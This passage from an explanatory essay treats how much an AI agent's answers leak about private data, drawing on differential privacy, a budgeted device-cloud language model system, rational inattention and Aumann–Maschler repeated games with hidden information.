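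Repetition weakens the guarantee. When the noise in each answer is independent, the factors by which the answers shift an observer's odds multiply, so n answers that are each ε-private are together only nε-private. The date-reading agent that errs one time in ten has an ε of ln 9, or 2.2. Five identical answers can shift an observer's odds by a factor of 9⁵ = 59,049. For the total ε to stay at 1 over 100 answers, each answer could have an ε of only 0.01 and would be right 50.25% of the time.

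### A budget for each answer

Yuan and colleagues designed a system in which the cloud sees only the approved question and the answer so far. The device adjusts the cloud's word probabilities to fit the private document. The system keeps a running total of how far these adjustments move the probabilities from a reference that doesn't depend on the document, and the adjustments stop when the total reaches a set limit.

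The budget limits both the mutual information and an observer's chance of guessing a secret. A successful guess needs information, just as a useful action does, so the sharper form of the usefulness bound also limits the probability of a correct guess under a given budget. With 4 nats (5.8 bits), nobody can guess a random six-digit code with a probability above 34%. Keeping that probability to 0.1% requires a budget of about 0.006 nats.

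On 300 school mathematics problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud, the smaller of two device models solved 41% alone and 83% with the cloud's help and no limit on the information revealed. That information was counted as 72 nats (104 bits) on average. With a limit of 16 nats, the model solved 2.4%, the same as the cloud without the numbers. In a separate run, a limit of 64 nats recovered about two-thirds of the gain from the cloud's help.

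The charges probably overstate what the answers reveal. Like the loss of a student with a privileged teacher, the average charge is the sum of the mutual information and the distance between the average answer and the reference. If the device's style differs from the cloud's in the same way whatever the document contains, the difference adds to the charges without revealing anything about the document. Numerals accounted for only 30% of the charges with the smaller device model.

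In another method, the cloud received each problem with its numbers hidden and wrote a program to solve it, which the device then ran privately on the real numbers. This solved 69% of the problems without revealing anything about the numbers to the cloud. Only the user needs the result, so the leakage a task requires depends on who sees the action.

### Rational inattention

Economists have a theory of people who could learn more before choosing but find it too costly. Christopher Sims introduced it under the name rational inattention, and Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay applied it to choices among a few options. The chooser maximises

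expected payoff − λ × I(X;A),

where λ is the price of information. *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2020) interprets the mutual information as the number of yes-or-no questions the chooser asks. According to *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), a chooser who pays nothing for information can always find the better option, but one who has to pay may leave some uncertainty unresolved.

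*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) gives the solution. If u(a,x) is the payoff and λ is a price per nat, then

p(a|x) = p(a) e^(u(a,x)/λ) / Σ_b p(b) e^(u(b,x)/λ).

The chooser starts from how often they take each action overall and shifts towards actions that work well in the present case. The shift is larger when the penalty on revealing information is lower.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, with a penalty of 0.32 per bit of information. The formula then gives an optimal accuracy of 90%, which scores 0.9 on average, or 0.73 after a penalty of 0.17. Perfect accuracy would score 1, or 0.68 after a penalty of 0.32.

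If one answer is already 90% likely and the penalty on information is the same, the best policy is to give that answer every time and learn nothing. Perfect accuracy would add 0.1 to the payoff but incur a penalty of 0.15. The less likely answer therefore drops out of what *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* calls the *consideration set*, the options that a chooser sometimes picks.

The mathematics is the same if λ sets a penalty on how much the action reveals, such as one a developer applies during training. But a person who pays for information has an incentive not to acquire any that won't affect the choice. A language model receives the whole tool result whether it needs it or not, so that incentive does not keep irrelevant details out of its actions.

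### When ignoring the secret is the best policy

Models of rational inattention include a penalty on information as an assumption. In the repeated games of Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, the penalty arises because an opponent learns from the player's moves. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) traces the theory of these games to reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the early 1960s.

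In their standard example, two players play repeated rounds in one of two states, which stays the same throughout the game. One player knows the state, and each round she plays top or bottom. The other knows only that state 1 has probability p, and each round he plays left or right. In state 1, she wins a point from him if they play top and left. In state 2, she wins a point from him if they play bottom and right. No other combination scores. He sees her moves but not the score.

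If they play only once, she should play top in state 1 and bottom in state 2. With p = ½, he can't tell which side to avoid, and she wins half a point on average. But if they keep playing, he can infer the state from her first move. He then plays right forever in state 1 and left forever in state 2, and she never scores again.

Suppose that she ignores the state and plays top with probability t. She wins tp on average if he plays left, and (1 − t)(1 − p) if he plays right. Setting t to 1 − p makes both equal to

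p(1 − p),

so she earns that much per round whatever he does. At p = ½ this is a quarter of a point. Over 100 rounds, she wins 25 points by ignoring the state and half a point by using it from the start. If she knows which round is the last, she can use her knowledge there and raise the total to 25.25.

*Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) calls a strategy non-revealing if what the opponent observes has the same distribution in every state, which is the condition for zero leakage. Let u(p) be the most the informed player can guarantee per round with such strategies when the prior over states is p. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) restates Aumann and Maschler's result that the long-run value of the game is the *concavification* of u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u.

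A revealing move splits his belief p into several possible beliefs whose average is still p. Her expected payoff afterwards is the average of u at those beliefs, which lies on a straight line between points of the curve. The curve p(1 − p) lies above all such lines, so revealing anything lowers her long-run payoff. Where a curve dips below such a line, she gains by revealing something. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) shows that when the state doesn't change, she has an optimal strategy that reveals information only in the first round.

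The best amount to reveal can lie between nothing and everything. In the game below, both states are equally likely, and the numbers are the points she wins from him.

| State and her move | He plays left | He plays middle | He plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| state 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| state 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| state 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| state 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If she ignores the state, he plays right and she averages 0. If she reveals it, he plays middle in state 1 and left in state 2, and she still averages 0. Her best strategy is to choose one move at the start and repeat it in every round, picking top with probability ¾ in state 1 and bottom with probability ¾ in state 2. When he sees top, he is 75% sure of state 1, and left, middle and right give her 3, 1 and 1 points on average. When he sees bottom, they give her 1, 3 and 1. She therefore averages at least 1 point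 per round, and her moves reveal 1 − h(¼) ≈ 0.19 bits about the state, however long the game lasts.
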